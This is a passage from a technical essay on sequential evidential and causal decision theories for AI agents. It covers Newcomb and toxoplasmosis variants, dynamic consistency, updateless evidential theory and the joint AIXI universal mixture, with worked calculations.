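The difference costs the SPEDT agent nothing as long as it can decline to look. But suppose someone offers it $5,000 to look (own example). The best plan at the outset is then to look and take one box, which has an expected value of $995,000. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both boxes after looking, so it values the offer at $16,000 and declines, which leaves it with an expected $990,000. A resolute agent accepts and takes one box. If the agent has to look, the gap is much larger,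 because the sophisticated agent expects $11,000 and the resolute one $990,000. A sophisticated SPEDT agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced it to take one box.

The SAEDT agent would pay nothing for the device, because it values a compulsory look followed by one-boxing at 500,000, which is 1,000 less than a look followed by two-boxing. The SCDT agent assigns the same two values. Therefore, only an agent that counts the plan as evidence sees an advantage in a binding plan.

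Philosophers have examined this kind of reversal in Jeffrey's own theory. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever it considers a plan best at the start, it still considers the rest of that plan best at each later point the plan can reach. They give a familiar reason to want this property: an agent that foresees a reversal may pay to commit itself and end up poorer than if its preferences had been stable.

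Whether Jeffrey's theory has the property depends on how one reads a plan. "If the box is full, I take one" can be read as a material conditional, which is true whenever the box is not full or the agent takes one. A plan is then the claim that one of its possible endings comes about. Gerard Rothfus showed in *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020) that an agent that ranks plans this way can be dynamically inconsistent. Huttegger and Rothfus explain that this is possible because "A or B" can be better news than "C or D" even though C is better than A and D is better than B. This happens if "A or B" is strong evidence for B, "C or D" is strong evidence for C, and B is better than C.

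The looking problem has this structure (own observation). Let A be one-boxing when the box is empty (value 0) and B one-boxing when it is full (value 1,000,000). Let C and D be two-boxing in the same two situations (values 1,000 and 1,001,000). Two-boxing is better in each situation, but the box is 99% likely to be full given a plan to one-box and 1% likely given a plan to two-box. SPEDT appears to use the material reading, since it conditions on the event that the history agrees with the policy, and a history in which the box is empty agrees with any instruction about what to do when it is full.

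Huttegger and Rothfus instead propose reading plans as indicative conditionals, which concern what to do if the box in fact turns out to be full. They take two conditions from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under the first, the agent prefers "if X, then Y" to "if X, then Z" exactly when it prefers "X and Y" to "X and Z". Under the second, the plan's value is the sum of the values of its parts when the contingencies exclude each other and cover every case.

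The two conditions together guarantee dynamic consistency. Suppose a plan is best before some piece of news arrives. Because the values of the parts add up, its instruction for each possible piece of news must also be best, or swapping in a better instruction would improve the plan. By the other condition, that instruction is still best when the agent combines it with the news as a fact, so the agent still prefers it after hearing the news. The agent's own moves cannot cause a reversal on either reading, because the plan already took them into account. Reversals can arise only when the agent learns something from outside, as it does when it looks into the box.

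On the indicative reading, the evidential agent prefers from the start to take both boxes, whether it sees a full or an empty box, so it never adopts the plan to look and take one box. This makes the agent consistent but rules out the plan that would have been the best news about its wealth. Similarly, SAEDT's forecast of what the box will show does not depend on the later choice, so SAEDT can evaluate the instruction for each content separately, and its best plan at the outset is one it will carry out (own observation).

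### Ahmed's argument against the causal theory

Rothfus was replying to Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory and argued in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that the causal theory is the inconsistent one. Wolfgang Schwarz reconstructs the argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Causal theorists defend two-boxing on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows of a specific alternative that would have been better. Ahmed says that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that causal agents violate the sequential version.

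His example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing what the opaque box holds, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

| Choices | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
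|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet on inaccuracy | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on inaccuracy | 175 | −25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was accurate, whether it took one box or both. A causal agent that foresees this takes one box if it thinks the predictor expected one-boxing (for $125 rather than $25), and both if it thinks the predictor expected two-boxing (for $25 rather than −$75). Either way, it knows that another sequence of choices would have paid more. Whatever the prediction was, two-boxing and betting on inaccuracy pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting on accuracy, and one-boxing and betting on inaccuracy also pays more than two-boxing and betting on accuracy.

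The evidential agent one-boxes and bets on accuracy too, whether it chooses the acts one at a time or as a package. It does not accept the principle, so the better alternative is no objection to its choices. The SCDT agent behaves the same way, but for a worse reason. It reasons evidentially about effects that arrive late, and the box's content is revealed only after the bet. With a 1% error rate, it values one-boxing at 123 and two-boxing at 25 (own calculation).

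Schwarz rejects the sequential principle. Under the original principle, an agent should make the most of its present situation. At the first choice the agent does not control the bet, and at the bet it no longer controls the first choice, so it should treat its later acts like another person's. In a prisoner's dilemma, two defectors both know that each would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Schwarz concedes that a puzzle remains, because nothing relevant happens between the two steps and the agent may have the same desires and beliefs about the world at both.

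Being able to bind oneself can even leave an agent worse off. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a variant in which the agent may decide how many boxes to take by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. He favours a causal theory in which the agent may choose only an option that still looks best once it expects to choose it, and takes the best such option if there are several. When this agent faces the steps separately, it one-boxes, bets on accuracy and gets $125. If it had to settle on a whole plan, any plan with a definite number of boxes would stop looking best once the agent expected to follow it. The only remaining plan would be to toss the coin and bet on inaccuracy, which is worth $75 on average. The predictor foresees that the agent will randomise, so the agent is no longer assured of a full box. In the contract problem, binding helps the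 causal agent because it secures the million.

In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus answered Ahmed with an example due to Brian Skyrms and concluded that evidentialists fare little better. But Ahmed's causal agent goes against its preferred plan without receiving any news, whereas under Jeffrey's theory a preferred plan can fail only when news arrives. An agent that follows Jeffrey's theory and reads its plans as indicatives avoids even that failure.

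### Winning as a standard

Everitt and colleagues hold that the better theory is the one that wins. By that standard, the evidential theories are better in both problems. When the contract is offered, the evidential agents average $990,000, while the SCDT agent gets $700,000. In the looking problem, if the predictor is right about real agents 99% of the time, evidential agents that don't look average $990,000, while SCDT agents average $11,000 (own calculation).

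The standard has a stranger result when the agent can look into the box. Everitt and colleagues say that the winning behaviour there is to be indifferent to looking and take one box, but none of their three theories recommends this. The SCDT agent is indifferent but takes both boxes, while the evidential agents take one box only because they avoid looking. If made to look, agents of all three kinds take both boxes and average $11,000. To win, an agent that saw a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other would have to take only the million. In the rare cases where the predictor had erred, it would have to take only a box that it could see was empty.

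Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards a disposition rather than a choice. Schwarz says that the predictor gives evidential agents better options. They choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while causal agents choose between nothing and $1,000. Causal agents take the larger of their two sums, and evidential agents take the smaller. Evidential agents are richer because of what was in the box when they arrived, and a causal agent in their place would have made $1,000 more.

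The contract supports this reply. The SCDT agent recognizes the value of being predicted to one-box, since it pays $300,000 for this while the payment can still affect the prediction. Once the prediction can no longer be affected, the agent will not sign even for free. Looking into the box also supports the reply, because an evidential agent that knows what the box contains takes both boxes. It knows beforehand that it would do so whatever it saw, and it one-boxes only while it does not know the contents.

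The reply is weaker when the agent is a program that the predictor has read. Such an agent has no disposition apart from the rule by which it chooses, so one can hardly praise the choice and blame the disposition. A designer who writes the program before the prediction should write a one-boxer, and a causal designer would agree, because writing the program influences what the predictor does. The dispute remains for an agent that begins to deliberate after the predictor has filled the box. (A learner that meets the same predictor many times has a different problem, since its choice today may affect later predictions.)

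For that agent, the instruction to win is ambiguous. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 if we hold the content of the box fixed, but one-boxing wins by $979,000 if we hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the content vary with the act. We cannot settle which comparison is right by counting the money afterwards, because causal and evidential theorists agree about how much each agent receives.

DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that what it means to win is itself a normative question. DiGiovanni favours the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that an agent at different times is no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. On this view, an agent has no duty to carry out a plan merely because it once preferred it. The SPEDT agent that looks into a full box and takes both boxes therefore makes no mistake, even if an hour earlier it would have paid $979,000 to prevent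 itself from doing so.

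## The parasite and the doctor: where two evidential rules disagree

The two evidential theories, SAEDT and SPEDT, recommend the same behaviour in both variants of Newcomb's problem, although they sometimes assign different values to a policy. They recommend different actions in only one of the problems that Everitt and colleagues analyse. This is a version of the toxoplasmosis problem with an added first step, in which the agent can see a doctor, who removes the parasite.

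### The three policies and their values

The agent is infected with the parasite with probability one half. Seeing the doctor reduces utility by 4 and prevents any illness. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to go, so the visit is no evidence about infection. An infected agent that stays away falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that stays away always meets the kitten. As in the one-shot problem, petting has utility 1, illness has utility −10, and infected agents pet with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. An infected agent that meets the kitten falls ill afterwards whether it pets or not, so an untreated infection always reduces utility by 10.

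Among agents that stay away from the doctor, 40% fall ill at the first step and 60% meet a kitten. Only one in six of those that meet a kitten is infected, so meeting one is good news. For an evidential agent, leaving the kitten alone lowers the probability of infection from 1/6 to 1/21, while petting it raises the probability to 4/9. Once the kitten is there, both evidential theories therefore value leaving it alone at −10/21 and petting it at −31/9. Under SCDT the probability stays at 1/6, so petting is worth −2/3 and leaving the kitten alone −5/3 (own calculation, except for the value −10/21). The notebook by Leike and Everitt gives the value of each policy at the outset.

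| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay away, leave the kitten alone | −30/7 (−4.29) | −110/31 (−3.55) | −5 |
| Stay away, pet the kitten | −91/15 (−6.07) | −131/19 (−6.89) | −22/5 (−4.40) |

The SAEDT and SCDT agents see the doctor. The SPEDT agent stays away and plans to leave the kitten alone. SAEDT values that plan at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7. SPEDT uses the same value for the second step but gives early illness a probability of 10/31 instead of 2/5, so the plan is worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31. (The paper's appendix misprints 10/31 as 20/31 at one point, and its last paragraph has the SPEDT agent petting the cat where it should have the agent leaving it alone.)

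The SPEDT agent would pay the doctor up to 3.55, the SAEDT agent up to 4.29 and the SCDT agent up to 4.40 (own calculation). The two evidential rules therefore disagree only over a fairly narrow range of fees, which includes the fee of 4.

The SAEDT value is also odd. An agent that stays away and never pets loses 10 if it is infected and nothing if it is healthy. The SAEDT agent initially assigns probability one half to being infected, so one would expect it to value this policy at −5. Its value is instead −4.29 because the agent foresees that it will consider infection less likely once it has left a kitten alone, and it uses that later probability to value the branch with the kitten (own observation).

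If infection does not depend on which theory an agent follows, SAEDT and SCDT agents average −4 and SPEDT agents average −5 (own calculation). Everitt and colleagues say that both evidential theories perform suboptimally in the toxoplasmosis problems. In this problem, the SAEDT agent's only fault is in what it plans to do if it meets a kitten, which never happens.

### A choice that makes no difference

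Everitt and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the agent's plan for the kitten. From the start, the SPEDT agent treats its plan to leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it has less reason than the SAEDT agent to pay the doctor. The result also depends on a feature of the model unrelated to the kitten.

Every history in the model contains two actions, even if the agent falls ill at the first step. A sick agent therefore has to choose between two actions that affect nothing. Leike and Everitt call these empty actions and note in their code that the actions serve only to bring the history to length two. The model gives each one probability 0.5. A policy has to prescribe one of them, so SPEDT discards the half of the early-illness histories in which the sick agent takes the other.

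We can test the explanation by letting p be the probability of the empty action that the policy prescribes (own calculation, as is the rest of this subsection). Among agents that stay away, a share of 0.4p falls ill early and then matches the policy. A further 0.02 are infected, meet the kitten and leave it alone, and 0.4 are healthy and leave it alone. Only the healthy ones avoid the loss of 10, so under SPEDT the plan to stay away and not pet is worth

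−10 × (0.4p + 0.02) / (0.4p + 0.42) = −(2p + 0.1) / (0.2p + 0.21)

| p | Probability of infection, given the policy | Value of staying away | SPEDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.30 | stay away |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −3.55 | stay away |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | −4.29 | see the doctor |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | −4.87 | see the doctor |
| 1 | 0.51 | −5.12 | see the doctor |

The value falls below −4 once p exceeds about 0.62. At p = 1 the sick agent has only one available action, which is arguably the most natural way to model a choice that doesn't matter. The SPEDT agent then sees the doctor and would pay more for the visit than the SAEDT agent would. Its plan to leave kittens alone is even slight evidence of infection, raising the probability from 1/2 to 21/41. If the sick agent instead had ten equally likely empty actions, p would be 0.1 and the SPEDT agent would refuse to pay even 2 for the doctor.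 An agent's opinion of its health should not depend on how many empty actions a sick agent has.

At p = 0.7, SPEDT and SAEDT give the plan the same value. To forecast the first percept, SPEDT in effect multiplies SAEDT's probability for each percept by the probability that the agent's next action will match the policy, then rescales the results. After a kitten appears, restraint has an overall probability of 0.42/0.6 = 0.7 under the model. If the prescribed empty action also has probability 0.7, multiplying and rescaling leave the forecast unchanged. In the published example, the meaningless empty action happens to be less probable than restraint, so SPEDT gives early illness less weight and favors staying away from the doctor.

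### Matching a policy and being disposed to follow it

SPEDT conditions on the agent's actions matching the policy, not on the agent being disposed to follow it. Of the infected agents that stay away, 80% fall ill before they can meet a kitten. Their actions match the instruction to leave kittens alone, even if they would have petted any kitten they met, because they never get a chance to break it.

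At p = 1, an infected agent therefore matches the rest of the policy with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. A healthy agent always meets the kitten, so it matches with probability 0.8. Infected agents break the rule less often because they are tempted less often, which slightly outweighs their greater fondness for cats. The two probabilities are equal at p = 0.95, and below that, matching the policy is evidence of health (own calculation). At p = 0.5, most of this evidence comes from the empty action, which an infected agent that falls ill early gets "wrong" half of the time.

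For the same reason, in the looking problem SPEDT gives no credit to an agent that finds the opaque box empty but would have taken one box if it had found the box full.

### Improbable actions and time consistency

Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that a SPEDT agent might come to think rain unlikely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rains. Conditioning on this plan would discard most histories with rain. They answer that this strategy fails because most such plans are not time consistent. Once it rains, the improbable action is usually not the best one, so the agent would not take it.

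This answer does not cover cases in which the agent is indifferent, as a sick agent is in the doctor problem. Both empty actions are worth 0, so a policy can prescribe either and still be optimal and time consistent. Suppose one has probability 0.9 under the model and the other 0.1 (own example). If the policy prescribes the probable action, staying away is worth −4.87 and the agent sees the doctor. If it prescribes the improbable one, staying away is worth −1.30 and the agent does not go. Both policies satisfy the definition after every history, yet they lead to different decisions about the doctor. An agent that breaks ties by maximising its value at the outset can choose the improbable action without losing any value, and will do so, thereby persuading itself that it is probably healthy.

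The definition has no rule for ties. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on identifying agents in causal models, assumes that an agent has a fixed order of preference over its decision rules and takes the first when several are equally good. With this rule, a SPEDT agent could no longer choose an empty action for the sake of the good news, but whether it saw the doctor would still depend on which empty action came first in the order.

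The other gap concerns improbable actions that really are best. Suppose it rains with probability one half and the weather has no connection with the agent. The model gives probability 0.1 to the action that is best in rain and 0.9 to the action that is best in dry weather. A time-consistent policy prescribes both. Given this policy, SPEDT puts the probability of rain at

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

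while SAEDT leaves it at one half (own example). The SPEDT agent will prepare too little for rain, and not because it has chosen a convenient plan. It simply expects to act sensibly in a situation where its model expects it not to.

A more accurate self-model would help, because an agent that gave high probability to its own best actions would discard few histories. But if infected and healthy agents were equally certain to treat a kitten the same way, the evidence of health would disappear, as in the one-shot problem. Staying away would then be worth at most −4.4 under all three theories, and every agent would see the doctor (own calculation).

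### The policy as a variable

The alternative is to include the policy in the causal graph, as MacDermott and colleagues do. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has an additional parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is a decision rule, which gives an action for each possible observation. The agent can then condition on having a certain rule, even if some of the rule's instructions never apply. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses such graphs for agents with several decisions, where each decision has its own rule variable and a policy is the set of these rules.

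In the doctor problem, the rule for the second decision contains one instruction for meeting a kitten and another for being sick. Suppose 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy agents have the instruction to leave a kitten alone, and the instruction for sickness is independent of everything else. This model gives every history the same probability as the original model does. But if the agent conditions on a rule that includes leaving kittens alone, its probability of infection is now 0.2, regardless of p. The probability of the sickness instruction multiplies the infected and healthy cases equally, so it cancels.

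Staying away with this rule is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, while staying away with a rule to pet is worth −7.64. Seeing the doctor is still worth −4, so the agent stays away (own calculation). Its reason is exactly the one Everitt and colleagues gave. Their explanation is therefore correct for an agent that conditions on its disposition, but SPEDT as they define it does not condition on it.

The change also matters when the agent can see into Newcomb's opaque box. MacDermott and colleagues consider a predictor that fills this box if it expects the agent to take only that box *on seeing it full*. An agent that takes one box when the opaque box is full and both when it is empty then finds it full 99% of the time and averages $990,010. SPEDT values the same policy at $500,500 in the looking problem, where the model links the prediction only to the agent's actual choice. Predicting the agent's response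 to a full box also avoids a paradox. An agent that took one box when the opaque box was empty and both when it was full would falsify every prediction of its actual choice, but a prediction of what it would do on seeing a full box can still be correct.

MacDermott and colleagues call the rule that conditions on the policy updateless evidential decision theory. An agent following this rule sets aside what it has seen when it evaluates policies, so it takes only the box with the million even when it can see the money. None of the three sequential theories recommends this. Conditioning on the policy and setting aside observations are both necessary. An agent that evaluated policies but first took account of the full box would already be sure of the million, and would take the extra $1,000.

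This theory needs probabilities for rules, which a record of histories does not determine. The figure of 0.8 for infected agents could mean that four in five of them always pet kittens, or that each of them pets a kitten four times out of five. On the second reading, no agents have the definite rule "never pet", so there is nothing to condition on. MacDermott and colleagues usually assume definite rules, and model a randomising agent as one that observes a random signal. Nor can one learn from histories what healthy agents would do if they fell ill, because healthy agents never fall ill. Suppose 10% of healthy agents and half of infected ones have the prescribed instruction for sickness. The probability of infection given the policy would then be 0.56, and the agent would see the doctor (own calculation). The empty choice would be evidence about infection in this case, but no one could collect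 such evidence by watching what agents do. If the agent is a program, one might be able to read its rule from the source code.

The parasite may not be able to influence the rule at all. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), the arrows into a rule variable represent how a rational agent chooses its rule, given the structure of the game and the other rules. The doctor problem also needs an arrow from the parasite to the rule. If all agents choose their rules by the same calculation, and the parasite does not alter the calculation or its inputs, the correlation disappears. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential theory gives the recommendations they want, except perhaps in problems like the smoking lesion, the older version of the toxoplasmosis problem. They note that philosophers question whether that problem is well defined.

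The post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to construct a version without this defect. Half of a population of robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10, and the other half value it at −1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots use their utilities to choose, but they don't know which utilities they have and cannot observe their own deliberation, so they can learn their type only from what they do. A hidden fact therefore influences the decision of an agent that calculates expected utility.

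Suppose every robot also smokes occasionally at random. If all smoke-lovers smoked by choice, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the hunter's list, so an evidential smoke-lover would abstain. If none did, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, so an evidential smoke-lover would smoke. Evidential smoke-lovers settle at a smoking rate only one and a half times the random rate (own calculation). Causal smoke-lovers always smoke and gain 10, since abstaining saves nobody. The post's author argues that choosing a whole policy in advance does not help the evidential robots, because they have no useful, more ignorant standpoint from which to choose it.

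A reader's comment on the post objects that the robots' calculation is inconsistent, because a smoke-lover gives weight to the possibility that it is not one but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The commenter changes the payoffs so that a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 otherwise, while the other robots never want to smoke. The hunter still destroys all smoke-lovers. The evidential smoke-lover infers its type from its choice, smokes and gains 10. The causal smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. Another reader defends the causal choice, arguing that a robot with no other way of knowing its type has good reason not to take the risk.

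## Joint AIXI: one universal prediction for actions and percepts

In the problems so far, a modeller told the agent how likely it was to pet a kitten or take one box. An agent that learns has to estimate such probabilities from its own history. The most direct method is to use one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter seem to be the first to analyse it in detail.

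### Two universal mixtures

Like AIXI, joint AIXI averages over all hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but its hypotheses do not take the actions as inputs. Each gives a probability to every possible history, so the same rules have to account for what the agent does and for what it observes. If νᵢ is a hypothesis and wᵢ its initial weight, the joint mixture U is

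U(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ × νᵢ(h)

To plan, joint AIXI needs percept probabilities for each action it might take, and it gets them by conditioning:

U(e | ha) = Σᵢ wᵢ(ha) × νᵢ(e | ha), where wᵢ(ha) = wᵢ × νᵢ(ha) / U(ha)

It then follows the policy with the highest expected utility under these forecasts. The evidential reasoning takes place in the weights wᵢ(ha). At the second action, for example, a hypothesis's probability for the history is

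νᵢ(a₁e₁a₂) = νᵢ(a₁) × νᵢ(e₁ | a₁) × νᵢ(a₂ | a₁e₁)

AIXI updates its weights by the middle factor alone, while joint AIXI uses all three. In joint AIXI, an action therefore shifts weight toward the hypotheses that assigned it a higher probability, even when the agent is still considering that action. Wyeth and Hutter call the result a kind of SAEDT, with the true hypothesis as the hidden state.

The lever from the first section shows the difference (own example). It pays out with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, and each hypothesis has weight one half. Suppose the first hypothesis also assigns probability 0.2 to the agent pulling the lever, and the second assigns 0.8.

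| | AIXI | Joint AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first hypothesis after the pull | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Forecast probability of a payout | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Weight of the first hypothesis after a payout | 0.75 | 0.43 |

With only these two hypotheses, joint AIXI can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose it pulls ten times and gets nine payouts. AIXI would be almost certain of the first hypothesis, but joint AIXI gives it a weight of only 0.003, because the ten pulls lower its odds by a factor of about a million and their outcomes raise them by a factor of only 2,800. Joint AIXI therefore still gives a payout a probability of about 30%.

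The universal list also contains hypotheses that combine the better payout rate with the better prediction of the agent. Suppose one of these assigns probability 0.9 to a payout and 0.8 to a pull, and starts with a weight of 0.001. After the same ten pulls, its weight is about 0.85 (own calculation). Joint AIXI can therefore recover from misleading evidence about itself if some hypothesis predicts both its actions and its percepts well.

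An action is evidence about the environment only if the hypotheses link the two. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a third mixture, which pairs every policy on a list with every environment on a list and weights each pair by the product of a policy weight and an environment weight. When the agent acts, the policy weights change but the environment weights do not. This mixture's forecasts match AIXI's up to a constant factor. In the lever example, the forecast of a payout would stay at 0.6 after a pull.

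### An environment that copies the action

The simplest test is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the percept is a reward equal to the action. This pattern is easy to see after a few rounds, whatever the actions were.

AIXI's mixture is sure to learn to predict the copying environment's percepts, because it dominates every environment on its list. One predictor dominates another if there is a constant c above zero such that the first gives every history, of any length, at least c times the probability that the second gives it. Here c can be the initial weight of the copying environment. That environment gives probability 1 to the correct percepts, so AIXI's mixture gives any run of correct percepts a probability of at least c, whatever its length and whatever the actions. If c is 1/1000, the mixture can give the correct percept a probability of one half or lower at most nine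 times in total (own calculation).

Joint AIXI's mixture has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability this mixture gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. No constant c works for that sequence, so the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's. They conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint one either, because using actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

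The result is surprising because the joint mixture dominates the mixture of independent pairs in the probabilities it assigns to whole histories. This dominance does not carry over to forecasts of percepts given actions, because a hypothesis may have a large weight merely from predicting the actions well, and its percept forecasts then count for more than they should.

### How the prediction fails

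The theorem comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies sequences in which only some of the symbols follow a rule. The main motivation was classification. A program that learns to recognise handwritten letters has to predict each label from its image, but it shouldn't need to predict the next image. In joint AIXI, the percepts are the symbols that follow a rule, and the actions need not follow one.

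The failure depends on the universal distribution being a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of a sequence's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far. This happens because some programs print part of a sequence and then halt or run forever without printing more, and no general method can identify and remove them. If a beginning has probability 0.5 and its two continuations have probability 0.2 each, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the sequence stops there. Given the beginning, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.4, and the sequence ends with probability 0.2 (own example).

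Lattimore and colleagues construct a string after which, under the distribution, almost certainly nothing follows. They choose a number n and approximate the distribution from below. Whenever the approximate probability of the string followed by one of the two possible symbols exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, they append the other symbol. Each step excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so the process must stop, and both continuations of the finished string then have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

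The string itself is far more probable, because a program that contains n can carry out the same procedure and print the string. Such a program needs only about 2 log₂ n bits to store n. For n = 100, ignoring constants, the string has probability at least about 2⁻¹³, while its two continuations together have probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

They then join strings of this kind end to end and write every symbol twice. Reading the first symbol of each pair as the action and the second as the percept gives a history of the copying environment. Infinitely often, just after an action, the universal distribution assigns a probability above some fixed positive bound to no percept following. This probability comes from programs that predicted the actions exactly and then printed nothing more. A hypothesis that combines the copying rule with coin-tossing for the actions predicts the percepts correctly, but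 its weight relative to these programs halves with every action in the string (own observation).

The joint mixture does not come to expect the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues point out that its probability for the correct symbol stays above a positive constant, and that one could still predict well by picking the more probable of the two symbols.

The missing probability can, however, change which action a planning agent chooses. Suppose ten steps remain in the copying environment, and the agent expects to collect every reward after this step if the history continues. If the chance of continuing is 0.3 after action 1 and 0.9 after action 0, the expected reward is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for action 1 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for action 0 (own example). The agent chooses 0 and forgoes this step's reward, although it knows that the percept will copy the action.

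This calculation treats the end of the sequence as a real event, after which the agent gets nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers a second reading, in which the missing probability is a defect of the predictor. The history may well continue, but the predictor does not determine how to divide the missing probability among the continuations. We could then use any ordinary probability distribution that gives each outcome at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The two readings can lead to different values, so a designer who gives AIXI a more general utility function has to choose between them.

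### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff's remedy was to divide the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities. If the correct percept has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.001, they become 0.997 and 0.003 (own example). Most researchers have left this step out for technical convenience because it seldom makes a difference, but Lattimore and colleagues were surprised to find that it does here.

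They prove that if a computable rule correctly predicts certain symbols of a sequence, the probability the normalised distribution gives those symbols tends to 1. The other symbols can be anything. The rule must itself determine where it applies, and it must apply infinitely often.

This works because a program that prints the history so far and then a symbol that breaks the rule can be treated as a description of a single finite string, with the violation marking its end. For any infinite sequence, as n grows, the probability that a program describes exactly the first n symbols becomes negligible compared with the probability that a program prints a sequence beginning with them. The correct symbol therefore becomes more probable than the wrong one by an ever larger factor. Normalisation then removes the only other alternative, that the sequence ends.

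Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. If a deterministic environment on AIXI's list keeps producing percepts for a given sequence of actions, the normalised joint mixture's probability for the actual next percept tends to 1. This holds even if the environment would fail to respond after some other sequence of actions, because Lattimore and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that give an answer only along the history that occurs (own observation).

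The theorem doesn't cover environments with chance in them, so when the actions are arbitrary it doesn't apply even to the lever that pays out with probability 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to such environments, but the question is open. Lattimore and colleagues also leave open how fast the predictions improve, whereas AIXI's mixture has a bound on its total error. Finally, the theorem concerns only the actions the agent takes. In the copying environment, an agent that always chose 0 would learn to expect 0 but might never learn what happens when it chooses 1 (own observation).

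### Whether joint AIXI would choose the bad actions

Both theorems allow someone other than the agent to choose the actions, and the failure occurs only when an adversary works against the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because they know of no useful guarantee about the agent's own actions. If a program could approximate joint AIXI's policy from below, the policy and the environment together would be one of joint AIXI's hypotheses. Joint AIXI would then have a grain of truth, and the classic convergence theorem would apply. But an optimal planner is generally harder to compute than the hypotheses it plans with.

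A bad sequence of actions cannot be computable, because a computable sequence in the copying environment would produce a computable history, which the joint mixture learns. Any sequence that eventually consists only of 1s is computable, so a bad sequence must contain infinitely many 0s. To produce one, joint AIXI would have to turn down a reward infinitely often (own observation). The calculation with ten remaining steps shows how it might turn down a reward once, but nobody has shown whether it would do so infinitely often.

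The negative theorem therefore does not prove that joint AIXI behaves badly. As Meulemans and colleagues note, Wyeth and Hutter used the agent to make a suspected failure precise and did not offer it as a good design. They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments that take actions as inputs.

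### A mixture that updates on percepts alone

In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture, which they consider arguably more natural. It turns each of the same joint hypotheses into an environment by keeping its percept probabilities given the history and the action and dropping its action probabilities. It then averages these environments and updates their weights on percepts alone. Joint AIXI averages the joint hypotheses first and then conditions the average on the action.

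The joint mixture U can be approximated from below, so it is one of its own hypotheses. AIXI's mixture, combined with any policy that can be approximated from below, is another. U therefore contains both an evidential forecaster and a causal one, and it dominates both. Wyeth and Hutter remark that U seems to give weight to both decision theories but to evaluate them by the causal standard, because an action by itself never changes the weights.

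Suppose the two forecasters have equal weight when the agent pulls the lever. As in the table, the evidential forecaster gives a payout a probability of 0.42 and the other forecaster gives it 0.6, so the combined forecast is 0.51. The evidential forecaster's weight then falls to 0.41 after a payout or rises to 0.59 after a failure (own example).

Judged this way, the better forecaster is the one that better predicts what follows the actions the agent actually takes, which need not be the causal forecaster. For example, an agent might meet ten accurate Newcomb predictors in turn, take one box each time and find a million each time. If one forecaster gave probability 0.99 to a full box after one-boxing and the other gave one half, the ten results would favour the first by a factor of about 926 (own calculation).

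Because the new mixture dominates AIXI's, it also dominates every environment on AIXI's list. It therefore learns the copying environment under any sequence of actions, without normalisation and even if the environment involves chance (own observation). However, the definition is incomplete, because some hypotheses give probability zero to an action that the agent then takes, which leaves their percept probabilities after that action undefined. Joint AIXI drops such hypotheses, but here the action is not allowed to change their weights, so a designer would have to decide what they predict (own observation). Wyeth and Hutter do not develop the mixture further or study an agent that uses it.

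### Actions the agent intends to take

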